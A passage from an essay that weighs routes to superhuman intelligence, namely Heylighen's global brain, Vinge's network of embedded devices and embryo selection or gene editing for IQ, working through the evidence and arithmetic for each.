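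Some of the stability came from the design. A fixed reward makes less difference once the totals are high, so the lists would have settled even if people had kept disagreeing. People also preferred words near the top, and only about one in four asked to see more, so links that were already strong had an advantage. Popular nouns drew users away from the rest, especially in the first run, and the less visited nouns remained poorly connected. Symmetry reduced this effect by creating links out of the popular groups.

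A network can also be stable without being accurate. In *Adaptive Hypertext Networks That Learn The Common Semantics Of Their Users*, Bollen admitted that he was not yet sure the networks represented anything real. For a later test, described in *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, Bollen and Heylighen wrote a program that browsed according to a fixed map of associations. Twenty networks learned from it separately, over 3,000 moves each. On average, their links correlated at 0.79 with each other and 0.82 with the map, where 1 would be a perfect match. The rules can therefore recover a pattern of associations from browsing alone. It is less certain that the original networks matched what people really associate, because the map came from the experiments' own data.

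None of this is collective intelligence by Heylighen's standard in *Collective Intelligence and its Implementation on the Web*, which requires a group to find more or better solutions than its members would find between them working separately. The noun networks had no problems to solve, and any participant could have said that "mind" goes with "thought".

Heylighen argued that better links should lead to better solutions. He represented a problem as a map in which each point is a possible situation and each link is an action that leads from one situation to another. The strength of a link shows how promising the action looks. To solve the problem, someone follows the most promising link from each point, turning back at dead ends, until they reach the goal. They meet fewer dead ends when the strengths are more accurate. Ants build such a map when they mark the way to food with scent, and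 Heylighen thought the Web could become one for people.

An ant lays its trail on the way back from food it has found, but a click only shows that someone expected a page to be interesting. In *Learning Webs*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Bollen and Heylighen described an extension that would account for how much users liked each page. That would filter out disappointing pages, but it would still measure whether people liked something, not whether it worked.

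Heylighen proposed spreading activation as a method for thinking. A program gives points to pages its user likes, passes the points along links in proportion to each link's strength, and recommends the pages that collect the most. Suppose a user likes two pages, which get one point each. Both have a link of strength 0.5 to a third page, and one also has a link of strength 0.8 to a fourth. The third page collects 1 point and the fourth 0.8, so the program recommends the third, although the strongest single link leads to the fourth. Because it follows links, the program can find relevant pages that contain none of the user's search words.

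Applying the learning rules to the whole Web would have required changing its communication protocol so that servers could exchange data on where visitors had come from. Heylighen recognised that one central database would be easier, but thought it fitted the idea badly and would probably be only a short-term solution. Search engines and online shops nevertheless used central databases, and the companies that own these databases decide what the systems learn to recommend.

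### Challenge propagation

According to PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain*, the Global Brain Institute started in 2012 with Heylighen as director. It set out to simulate a much broader kind of learning. Heylighen outlines the model in *The Global Brain*, a summary that shares its title with Russell's book. People and devices are agents in a network of links with different strengths. The links carry "challenges", which can be problems, questions or opportunities. An agent that receives a challenge tries to gain a benefit from it or avoid a penalty. A link becomes stronger when agents benefit from the challenges it carries to them.

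For example, a farmer might send a photograph of a diseased leaf to a neighbour, who passes it to a botanist. If the botanist is glad to have a rare specimen and replies with a treatment that saves the crop, the links between the three grow stronger, and the next such photograph is more likely to follow the same route. This would gradually solve the routing problem in Mayer-Kress and Barczys's estimate. It also improves on the noun experiments, because the reward depends on results rather than clicks.

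But a benefit to the agents is not always a benefit to the whole network. A false rumour that brings attention to everyone who repeats it would strengthen the links it travels along, just as news of a cure would. A simulation can show how a network develops when the programmer decides what counts as a benefit, but on the Internet advertisers, employers, governments and users each decide this for themselves, and they often disagree.

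### Heylighen's reply to Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that the intelligence explosion Good described was possible. Heylighen replied in 2012 with two arguments against it. If his arguments are sound, the global brain is the more likely form of superhuman intelligence.

Heylighen argued that intelligence needs a body and a world, because it develops when an agent acts, sees what happens and corrects itself. On this view, a program confined to a computer could not reach superhuman intelligence by thinking alone. A network of people and devices already has billions of bodies and sensors.

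Language models are strong evidence against the simplest version of this claim. They have no bodies and learned mostly from text, yet they write working software and answer hard questions about things they have never seen or touched. They don't rule out a weaker version, because people with bodies wrote the text, and the models learned from those people's contact with the world. Going further than those people did may require new contact, and how much depends on the subject. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run software by itself, so a model can learn from its mistakes in those areas without outside experiments. A new drug has to be tested in living cells, which takes time. Even then, the model needs access to a laboratory rather than a body, and the wait would slow down a global brain just as much.

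Language models also removed an advantage that Heylighen had claimed for the global brain in 2000. AI researchers had struggled to get enough knowledge into their programs, and he thought the global brain would avoid this problem by starting with the knowledge already in documents and people's heads. AI developers have since used such documents to train language models.

His second argument was that a program that repeatedly improved itself might stop making progress. Repeatedly applying an operation to its own result may lead to a fixed point, a value that the operation leaves unchanged. His example was taking the square root of 100 repeatedly, which gives 10, then about 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and 1.15, approaching 1.

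The conclusion depends entirely on which operation is repeated. Repeatedly squaring 100 gives 10,000, then 100 million, then 10 million billion, and the result grows without limit. Whether self-improvement is more like taking roots or more like squaring depends, as in Good's argument, on how hard each new improvement is to find.

Even if self-improvement settles, it could settle at a very high level. Suppose that human ability is 1 and that each new system's ability is ten times the square root of the previous one's. The sequence then goes 10, 31.6, 56.2, 75 and 86.6, and levels off at a fixed point of 100. There is no endless explosion, but the result is still a hundred times the human level. The argument also applies to the global brain, since its learning also consists of repeated small adjustments. The noun networks settled down after a few thousand choices.

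### Could AI get there first?

Heylighen made his most ambitious forecast in *Return to Eden?* (2013). He expected superhuman intelligence to be distributed across all people and artefacts rather than contained in a single AI system. Within a few decades, it would have practical versions of divine attributes, such as omniscience, meaning it would know everything needed to solve our problems. He also listed dangers along the way, including cascading failures in a highly connected world, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, and the loss of human abilities through passive living.

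Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician who founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen in 1996, replied in *Dialogue 11.1* (2015). He thought Heylighen had made a benevolent global brain plausible but had not given a strong argument that it was likely. Individual systems with artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle roughly the same range of problems as people) might become superintelligent and dominant before a global brain had time to flourish.

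This is mainly an objection about timing, and nothing in Heylighen's mechanisms implies that the global brain would develop faster than AI. He had earlier answered the fear that AI would replace humanity by arguing that evolution keeps and builds on what already works, so that "something plus brain will be always greater than just something". Neither claim is reliable. Evolution also discards traits that are no longer useful, such as the eyes of cave fish, and adding a human brain to a machine can make the result worse if the person is slow or overrules correct answers.

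Heylighen argued that people and groups who joined a global brain would gain such a competitive advantage that everyone else would have to follow. This argument also supports Goertzel's objection, because the same pressure would push people towards AI systems with few people in them if those turned out to be more effective.

### Surveillance and individuality

Many people fear that a global brain would turn them into the Borg, the *Star Trek* cyborgs who have no individual identity. Heylighen answered that a global brain needs people to differ. If everyone made the same choices, he wrote, it would be no smarter than one person. He also denied that the learning rules would impose the majority's taste. They keep the author's own links, and each page learns only from its visitors, so even very small groups could find like-minded people and connect their documents.

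Among the groups he expected to benefit were followers of Heaven's Gate, a cult whose members had killed themselves together in 1997. As this example shows, his answer overlooks that a network can contain many different groups while the members of each hear only from people who agree with them. Heylighen's solution to free riding makes this problem worse, because it relies on pressure to adopt the majority's beliefs as well as its rules of conduct. A global brain would need people to conform about honesty and cooperation but keep disagreeing about everything else, and he doesn't explain how to limit the pressure to honesty and cooperation.

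Heylighen responded to concerns about surveillance by saying that the rules don't require anyone's identity. They use only how often people who visit one page go on to another, and users could keep their personal profiles on their own computers. This is true of the frequency and symmetry rules, but transitivity also requires the system to recognise that the person who went from A to B is the same person who then went to C. The noun experiments followed each participant's path using cookies, small files that let a server recognise a returning browser. A record of someone's path through the whole Web can reveal who they are even if it contains no name. Heylighen acknowledged that no standard for making such data anonymous existed in 2000 and that many firms were already collecting information about their users. His argument describes how people could build a global brain that protects privacy,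 but the companies with the most data had little reason to build it that way.

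## Digital Gaia, or embedded processors as a single intelligence

Digital Gaia is Vinge's scenario of a superhuman network of embedded processors, in devices such as thermostats, door locks, streetlights and engine controllers. Any intelligence would have to come from the way these parts work together, whereas in Heylighen's global brain people do much of the thinking. The fair test for such a network is the organisation threshold, which requires it to outdo the best existing human organisations.

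### Reality as its own database

In *Talk for USENIX'05*, notes for a computing conference, Vinge (2005) suggested organising very large data systems by storing data about physical objects in the objects themselves. A chip in each object would store an identifier, calculate the object's position and exchange messages with chips in nearby objects. Through them, it would communicate with objects anywhere in the world.

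Suppose a nurse needs an infusion pump. An ordinary hospital database records the pump's location, but the record becomes wrong as soon as someone moves the pump without updating the database. In Vinge's version, the nurse's request passes from object to object until it reaches the pump, which reports its current position, so there is no separate record to go out of date. If the network also includes motors, valves and switches, it can act on the world as well as describe it.

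Vinge illustrated the idea with Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus*, which he described as being about a far-future conflict between large central computers and small ones that are everywhere. Engineers have also had to choose between the two, and their choice largely determines whether connected objects could form an intelligence of their own.

### From awakened objects to a superhuman being

In 1993 Vinge wrote only that our artefacts might *seem* to have woken together. He was still cautious in a 2006 talk to game developers, which Wallace (2006) transcribed in *Vernor Vinge on Out Cyberworld*. He said the real world would have awakened once millions of objects could identify and locate themselves, though "not in the sense of humanly intelligent", only in the sense that people call a phone smart. He imagined superhuman creativity coming instead from large numbers of people working together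 through the network.

Two years later Vinge listed the network of embedded processors as a possible superhuman being, and in 2010 he called Digital Gaia a "clearcut, credible path to the Singularity". In his notes he describes sensors, processors and devices that act on their surroundings, spread through all our artefacts and our bodies, but he doesn't explain how so many of them would produce superhuman problem-solving.

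The journalist Ivan Amato had made a similar leap in *The Planet Itself Is Becoming Self Aware* (2000), comparing the spread of cameras, microphones and strain gauges to the sensors in living flesh. But he noted that a brain interprets such signals with a model of the world and uses the results to plan. Adding sensors to a planet gives it more signals, but no model or plans.

### Ubiquitous computing

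The engineering began with the more modest aim of making computers so common and easy to use that people stop noticing them. Weiser (1991), in *The Computer for the 21st Century*, called this ubiquitous computing and described work on it at the Xerox research centre PARC. He wanted hundreds of computers in every room, ranging from tabs about the size of a sticky note to displays the size of a blackboard.

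Weiser thought these computers had to detect their own location, but he saw no need for a breakthrough in AI. One of his examples was an automatic diary. If several people wearing electronic badges spend time in the same room, they are probably having a meeting, probably about the files on the room's display. In another example, someone who has lost the manual for a garage door opener enters a code, and a tab in the manual's cover beeps until she finds it.

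These examples support the case for Digital Gaia by showing how much a network can do once it has good information about location, but they weaken it just as much by showing that a network can be very useful without being intelligent. Weiser compared the spread of computers to that of electric motors. A typical car of the time had 22 motors, and nobody expected them to form an intelligence together.

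### How the objects would find each other

Vinge's scenario needs far more precise positions than Weiser's. *Mike Villas's World* (Goldstein, 2004) explained the localizers on which Vinge based his fiction. A localizer is a small radio that exchanges pulses with about a dozen others within 10 to 20 metres and times the replies. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if a reply takes 100 billionths of a second, not counting the neighbour's own delay, the signal has travelled 30 metres and the neighbour is 15 metres away. By sharing many such distances, the localizers can work out their positions relative to each other without GPS. The company developing them had a pager-sized device that was accurate to within a centimetre.

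Smart dust was an attempt to shrink wireless sensors to the size of a grain of sand. Its designers wanted the sensors to coordinate by following simple rules and communicating only with their neighbours. For example, a sensor that detects a fire could send out the number 0. Its neighbours would adopt 1, their neighbours 2, and so on. People could then escape by moving towards higher numbers, even though no part of the network has a map of the building. But a person had to invent that rule, and a network that can only follow such rules can't solve a problem its designers never considered.

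Energy is another limit. Suppose a battery can power a radio continuously for 11 hours. If the radio is on for only a thousandth of the time, and nothing else uses power, the battery lasts about 460 days. But two neighbouring radios that switch on at random will both be on for only a millionth of the time, so they need synchronised clocks to communicate. Engineers also save power by processing readings on the spot and sending only the results, or by using a low-power sensor to wake one that uses more power. BBVA OpenMind gives accelerometers, which detect movement, as an example of low-power sensors.

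Bandwidth becomes a problem as the network grows. In a square grid of 10,000 devices that can reach only their immediate neighbours, a message between two random devices takes about 67 hops, so nearly all transmissions relay other devices' messages. Quadrupling the number of devices doubles the number of hops. Vinge avoided this by keeping the large cables for long distances and using localizers only for the last stretch.

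Early networks fell far short of his scenario. According to MIT Technology Review's *Casting the Wireless Sensor Net*, most had fewer than 100 nodes, because communication broke down in larger ones. A node cost close to $100, and its battery lasted months at best. Deborah Estrin, who directed a sensor-network centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, said everyone was interested but "it's a struggle to find the business model".

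### The Internet of Things

The business that did develop is the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning physical objects connected to networks. IoT Analytics' *State of Enterprise IoT* (2026) counted 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, 13% more than a year earlier. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) reported an earlier forecast from the same firm of 39 billion by 2030. These totals depend heavily on what analysts include. Saunders (2026), in *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*, put the number of IoT connections in 2025 at just over 4 billion, about a fifth of IoT Analytics' count.

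Even the higher figure is under three devices per person, compared with Weiser's hundreds per room. It is also far too low for a worldwide mesh of localizers. For each device to have a dozen neighbours within 20 metres, there must be about one per 105 square metres. Covering the Earth's land would take about 1.4 trillion devices, 67 times as many as IoT Analytics counted. If each lasted ten years, people would have to replace about 380 million every day. Vinge foresaw this problem too, and joked that we could end up "hip deep in dead nodes".

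Cities may already have enough devices, but the devices rarely coordinate with others nearby. Most report to a server that belongs to the manufacturer or owner. A typical example is the electronic shelf label, which shows the price that the shop's computer sends and has no need to exchange data with the label beside it. Transforma Insights expects inventory management, particularly these labels, to be one of the two largest groups of IoT devices by 2035, along with audio and video equipment such as televisions and smart speakers.

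Answering searches from a central server usually takes fewer messages than querying the objects themselves. Suppose a building contains a million objects and people make a thousand searches a day. If each search has to reach every object, the searches take a billion messages a day. An index on a server needs only one message per search and one whenever an object moves, so each object would have to move about a thousand times a day before the index needed as many messages.

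Servers also have mains power, can compare data from many customers, and spare rival manufacturers from making their devices compatible with each other. A manufacturer that runs the server can also charge for a continuing service. Local processing is better when a server's reply would arrive too late, as it would for a car's brakes. But a brake controller that reacts on its own is closer to a reflex than to part of a larger mind.

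### The Mirai botnet

The Mirai botnet of 2016, a network of hijacked machines, showed that ordinary devices can act together on a huge scale without any collective intelligence. Its malicious software took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders, mainly by trying factory-set passwords that their owners had never changed. Infected devices searched for others to infect, so the botnet spread without anyone choosing each one. Its operators could then order all the devices to flood one target with traffic. In October 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other services unreachable for large numbers of people.

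The devices were running a fixed program and following commands from a control server, but an outside observer might have thought that the world's cameras had suddenly woken with a common purpose. Coordinated action is therefore poor evidence for Digital Gaia unless someone has checked where the decisions are made.

In 2005 Vinge expected that a variety of software would prevent such a network from collapsing totally. But Mirai was able to infect devices from many manufacturers because they all had weak passwords. Vinge worried more about the hardware, because similar chips in almost everything could all fail at once, for example in an electromagnetic pulse. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, which he thought might save civilisation even if it saved relatively few lives.

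### Small models and models of the Earth

Advances in AI have made individual devices more capable. Google's Gemma 3 270M, released in 2025, is a language model with 270 million parameters, the numbers set during training. At four bits each, the parameters take up 135 megabytes, which fits on a phone. A typical embedded processor has less than one megabyte of working memory. It can run a small program that recognises a spoken command or the sound of a failing bearing, but not a general language model.

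Combining many such processors wouldn't easily solve this. A model that needs 500 gigabytes would have to be split among 500,000 devices with a megabyte each. If the data passed through them one after another, at a hundredth of a second per hop, one pass would take about 83 minutes, and a language model needs roughly one pass for every word it writes. Running devices in parallel would save time but increase the radio traffic that already limits large networks.

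Weather models come closest to a planet interpreting its own sensors. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI forecasting model as part of its regular service. The model starts each forecast from an estimate of the whole atmosphere that combines readings from satellites, aircraft, buoys and ground stations.

That work happens centrally because weather travels far. A weather system moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers 6,000 kilometres in five days, so a five-day forecast requires readings from another continent, not just from neighbouring barometers, and a model of what happens in between. Many problems that a superhuman network would have to solve, such as managing an epidemic or a power grid, also depend on distant events.

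Defenders of the scenario could reply that the data centres are part of the network. This makes Digital Gaia much more plausible, but it is then no longer a separate route. If a large AI model does the reasoning and billions of devices only supply its data and carry out its instructions, the result is Vinge's AI scenario with an extensive network of sensors.

### Intelligence as a planetary process

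The name Gaia comes from the hypothesis of James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis that life helps keep the Earth habitable. In 1993 Vinge compared the growth of the Internet to Margulis's picture of the biosphere as a data processor, but a million times faster. The astrophysicist Adam Frank and two colleagues have since proposed that a planet can have intelligence.

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, define planetary intelligence as the acquisition and use of collective knowledge on a planetary scale, integrated into the way the planet's systems work. They describe four stages:

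- **Immature biosphere.** Life exists but has little effect on the planet's air, water and rock.
- **Mature biosphere.** Life changes these systems strongly, and feedback between them may help keep conditions stable.
- **Immature technosphere.** Technology changes the planet without regard for the health of the civilisation that uses it. This is the Earth today.
- **Mature technosphere.** The civilisation has deliberately adjusted the feedback between its technology and the planet so that both can last.

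Frank and colleagues' main test is whether knowledge about the whole planet changes behaviour across it. The response to ozone loss partly meets this test. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them. Frank and colleagues call this case only "nascent" because individuals and governments still made the decisions locally.

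According to the University of Rochester, where Frank works, the paper is a self-described thought experiment. The paper doesn't claim that the Earth is already intelligent in the way a mature technosphere would be. *Planetary Intelligence*, a critical essay in the journal *Inference*, objected that nobody can rank the intelligence of biospheres, and asked whether an atmosphere with oxygen is smarter than one without. It also argued that if mature technospheres were common and lasted for billions of years, astronomers might have expected to see some sign of one.

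The lack of signs from other planets is weak evidence about whether such an intelligence could develop here. The objection about measurement is more serious, but it applies less to particular problems. For example, the 13 years between the ozone warning and the treaty are a rough measure of how quickly humanity responded, and could be compared with the time it takes to respond to another threat. A faster response would show a better-regulated planet, but not necessarily a superhuman intellect, since even a thermostat can regulate a room well without being able to do anything else.

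The idea is still useful for judging Digital Gaia because it focuses on what happens to the devices' information rather than on how many devices there are. By this standard, a few hundred instruments whose measurements led governments to ban a dangerous chemical did more than billions of shelf labels.

### Observations that would decide the matter

Traffic lights would make a good first test of Digital Gaia. Researchers could let the lights in a city coordinate only with their neighbours and compare travel times with those under the best central control system, using the same sensors. They could then close a bridge or change the direction of several streets without giving the lights new rules. The results would support the idea if the lights found a better solution than the central system and its engineers, particularly if the advantage grew as more lights joined. To count as superhuman,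 though, a network would have to do the same for many unrelated problems, including some it was not designed to solve.

Researchers could also replace the devices' processors with simple transmitters that send every reading to a server. If the system performed just as well, its intelligence did not come from the embedded network. It would also count against the scenario if the number of devices kept growing to 39 billion while nearly all the reasoning still happened in data centres, because that would show that processors can be connected on that scale without forming a single intelligence.

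## Raising human intelligence by selecting and editing embryos

Vinge's biological route to superhuman intelligence requires people to be born far more intelligent than anyone before them. Doctors could choose among a couple's embryos by their DNA, and biologists could repeat that selection over many generations of cells in a laboratory or edit the DNA directly. Each method would produce an individual person, who should be compared with the most intelligent individuals who have ever lived. Parents can already pay to choose among their embryos, but the gains are far too small to make anyone superhuman. Repeated selection and large-scale editing might do more, though neither yet works in humans.

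### IQ, heritability and polygenic scores

Intelligence tests include varied problems, such as completing patterns, defining words and remembering digits. People who do well on one kind tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the factor behind this overlap general cognitive ability. Test makers scale the results to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people have an IQ between 85 and 115, and about one in 740 scores above 145. An IQ is therefore a ranking against other people. If scores followed a bell curve even at the extremes, the highest IQ among eight billion people would be about 195, but no test could confirm it, because too few people reach that level to calibrate one.

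Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a given population that comes from genetic differences. *Effect of Polygenic Scores on the Relationship Between Psychosis and Cognitive Performance* puts the heritability of cognitive ability at around 50%. This doesn't mean that half of anyone's intelligence comes from their genes. If every child had equally good schooling, environmental differences would shrink and heritability would rise without any change in people's DNA.

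Genetic differences in intelligence come from thousands of variants, places where people's DNA differs, and almost all of them have tiny effects. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. A polygenic score then predicts a trait by adding up the effects of the variants a person carries. For example, if one variant adds 0.1 points per copy and another subtracts 0.05, someone with two copies of the first and one copy of the second gets 0.15 points from those two variants.

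Researchers usually measure a polygenic score's accuracy by R², the share of a trait's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that the score predicts. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* reports that a widely used public score for intelligence predicts about 5% of the variance among adults.

### What one round of selection can achieve

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a clinic can read the DNA of each from a few cells. If the parents implant the one with the highest polygenic score, the expected gain over a random choice is:

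gain in IQ points = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here i(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula divides by two because embryos from the same couple are siblings. Half of the score's variance in the population comes from differences between couples, which don't vary among one couple's embryos. The other half comes from the random mixture of DNA that each parent passes on, and parents can select only on this half.

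For ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54. A score with an R² of 0.05 gives a gain of 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 points. Doubling R² to 0.10 raises the gain to about 5.2 points.

| Embryos | i(n) | Gain at R² = 0.05 | Gain at R² = 0.10 | Gain at R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 24.3 |

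Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, because each further record is harder to beat.

The last column matches the assumption behind the best-known case for this route, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). In it, Shulman and Bostrom took the standard deviation among a couple's embryos to be 7.5 points, which the formula gives when R² is 0.50. With a heritability of 50%, they were in effect assuming a score that captures every genetic influence, so their figures are best read as a ceiling. Even so, they expected selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over the following 50 years.

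Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used the scores available at the time. They simulated embryo genomes from real genetic data and found an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. The Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that they assumed five embryos per couple, which is typical for one IVF cycle. Their result implies an R² of about 0.04 by the formula. Shulman and Bostrom's assumption would give 8.7 points with five embryos, so most of the disagreement is about how well the score predicts IQ.

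Karavani and colleagues also checked height scores in 28 large families with grown-up children. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and in five that child was shorter than the family average. With about ten children per family, picking a child at random would have found the tallest in about three families. The score predicted height better than chance, but parents who relied on it would often have been disappointed. Scores for IQ are less accurate than scores for height.

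The best embryo may also not survive freezing, and the second best may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis first based on scores available in 2016, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would ideally add about 3 IQ points. Allowing for the losses in two groups of real patients reduced the estimate to 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other.

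Small gains could still matter across a whole society. Shulman and Bostrom stressed that intellectual ability is a major input to scientific progress. If every child gained 5.2 IQ points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would roughly triple. But only about 1% of American parents were using IVF in 2016. If only their children gained 5.2 points, the number of people above 145 would rise by about 2%.

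### The scores that companies sell

Since 2025, companies have been selling predictions of intelligence directly to IVF patients. In June 2025, Nucleus Genomics announced a service that lets patients compare embryos on traits including IQ. Herasight, which launched publicly the same summer, also ranks embryos by predicted IQ. Orchid has concentrated on disease, and The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* lists schizophrenia, Alzheimer's and cancer among the conditions Orchid screens for. Much of the companies' published evidence is also about disease. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, deals with lifetime disease risk, so it is not evidence that a score for IQ works.

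Herasight has reported the most accurate score for cognitive ability so far. The company says the score predicts 16.4% of the variance on a short reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The score kept about 88% of its effect in a comparison of 4,642 pairs of siblings from the same study, which is more relevant to embryo selection. That leaves an R² of about 0.126 within families, for which the formula gives a gain of 5.8 points with ten embryos. Herasight argues that the true gain is larger, because a test that takes a few minutes measures general ability with a lot of random error. Its correction for that error would raise the gain to about 7.3 points.

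Outsiders cannot fully check these figures because Herasight withheld the details of how it built the score, for commercial reasons. The journal published the results against the advice of one reviewer, with an editor's note that nobody can independently verify the predicted variance without those details. Herasight also ran the same tests on a score built from published methods, to show that its broader conclusions don't depend on its own product.

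Independent results are less favourable. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, a King's College London study, reports that scores can predict up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. But about half of the predictive power came from differences between families. Better-off families, for example, may differ from poorer ones in both their DNA and their children's schooling, and a score built from data on unrelated people reflects both. If half of the 11% disappears among siblings, selecting from ten embryos gives a gain of 3.8 points. The true gain for the best available score probably lies between this and Herasight's figure. An independent test on siblings whose data went into neither score would narrow the range.

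How much scores can still improve is also disputed. The Infinitesimal used a study of siblings to estimate that a score based on common variants could never predict more than 14% of the variation within families, which would mean a gain of about 6 points from choosing among ten embryos. Herasight attributes such low ceilings to the same measurement error and puts the contribution of common variants at 35% or more, which would mean a gain of nearly 10 points. Better tests on large numbers of siblings could settle this. Neither gain would bring a child near the top of the human range unless the parents were already close to it.

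Scores are also less accurate outside the populations that supplied the data, which were mostly of European descent. In a study of American children, the effect of Herasight's score was 89% as large among Hispanic and Latino children as among European Americans, 66% as large among African Americans and 59% as large among East Asian Americans. The East Asian American figure is rough because that group had only 136 children. The effect is smaller because a score mostly counts genetic markers that tend to be inherited together with the variants that affect intelligence, and these inheritance patterns differ between populations.

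### Iterated selection and lab-grown eggs and sperm

Iterated embryo selection is meant to remove the limit that two parents' genes place on a single round of selection. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Carl Shulman with describing it in its current form in 2009. Biologists would create embryos from several donors, read the embryos' DNA and keep those with the highest genetic scores. They would take stem cells from these embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, and combine those to make new embryos. Each cycle would produce a new generation without waiting for anyone to grow up. After enough cycles, a woman would carry one of the final embryos to term.

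If every round worked as well as the first, ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add 115 points with Shulman and Bostrom's ideal score, or 58 with Herasight's uncorrected figure. But later rounds would achieve less, because the surviving embryos would increasingly carry the same variants, leaving less variation to select from. Breeding from a small group of relatives would also bring harmful recessive variants together. Any errors in the score would accumulate too, since each round favours variants whose benefits researchers have overestimated.

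Most families would also receive embryos unrelated to them, because the procedure would be too expensive to repeat for each couple. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guessed that it might cost between $1 million and $100 million. Crossing the final cells with the parents' own would make the children genetically related to them but undo much of the gain.

The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Biologists have produced working mouse eggs from stem cells and bred healthy pups from them, but nobody has done this with human cells. In September 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University reported a different method. They put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated human egg and made it discard half its chromosomes. Some of these eggs developed into early embryos after fertilisation, but with abnormal chromosomes. Even if the method becomes safe, each attempt would use up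 a donor egg, so it wouldn't supply the hundreds of eggs that iterated selection needs. Forecasters on the site Metaculus expected the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm in the 2030s. Even after such a birth, researchers would still be far from producing ten generations in a dish without seriously damaging the cells.

### Editing many sites at once

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it isn't limited to the gene variants the donors carry. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short guide molecule to find a matching stretch of DNA, which an enzyme then cuts. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and he later went to prison for it.

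He targeted a single gene. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated the possible effects of editing many sites, using estimates from existing genetic studies. Changing the ten most useful variants for each disease would cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2% and that of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. The risk of depression would fall less, from 15% to 9%. Five edits would lower average LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. By comparison, they cite calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by one standard deviation through selection.

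Visscher and colleagues' result for cholesterol doesn't apply to intelligence, which they didn't model. Some rare protective variants have large effects on cholesterol. Most people lack these variants, and gene editing could add them. Nobody has found similar variants for intelligence. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that a typical variant has an effect of about 0.2 IQ points, so a gain of 15 points would take about 75 successful edits and a gain of 100 points about 500.

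Editors would also have to know which variants to change. Selection can use a marker that usually accompanies the real cause, but editing that marker does nothing. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that as few as one in ten of the markers in a score may be real causes. In that case, five edits at 0.2 points each would add 0.1 points on average, and the 15-point gain would take 750 edits.

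Each further edit also adds a risk of changing DNA elsewhere by mistake. Visscher and colleagues nevertheless think that editing tens or hundreds of causal variants might become possible in about 30 years, as larger studies identify more of these variants and editing tools improve. If a few hundred correct edits became possible for intelligence, they could add several dozen IQ points, provided their effects still add up when combined in one person.

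Writing an entire genome from scratch would avoid the limit on the number of edits. The cost of making DNA has fallen for decades, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* extrapolated the trend to $10–30 million for a human genome around 2035. Making the DNA would not be enough, because a cell also needs the right chemical marks on its DNA to develop normally. If the genome departed from combinations of variants found in living people, designing it would also require a list of causal variants at least as good as the one needed for editing.

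### Whether the gains would continue beyond today's range

A simple model shows why some geneticists think very large gains are possible. If a person tosses 10,000 coins, the average number of heads is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If 100 billion people each did this, the highest count would be about 5,335, far below the maximum of 10,000, which is 100 standard deviations above the average. If intelligence depends on thousands of variants whose effects add up as the coins do, everyone who has ever lived has been close to the middle of what is genetically possible.

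Animal breeding offers some support. Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming* says that breeders have changed some domesticated populations by as much as 30 standard deviations, and that broiler chickens have grown to more than four times their 1957 size. It suggests that a similar approach could produce IQs above 1,000, which is well beyond its own examples, since 30 standard deviations above average would be an IQ of 550. The article also says that scores in this range may have no meaning.

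Size is easier to increase than intelligence because an animal can become larger by growing more of everything. Even so, fast-growing broiler chickens suffer from leg and heart problems. A brain has to keep its parts in balance on a limited supply of energy, and variants that each help slightly in ordinary people might together upset that balance. Visscher and colleagues accept that most genetic variation in the normal range is additive, but warn that large changes may reduce health and fertility, or even produce embryos that cannot survive.

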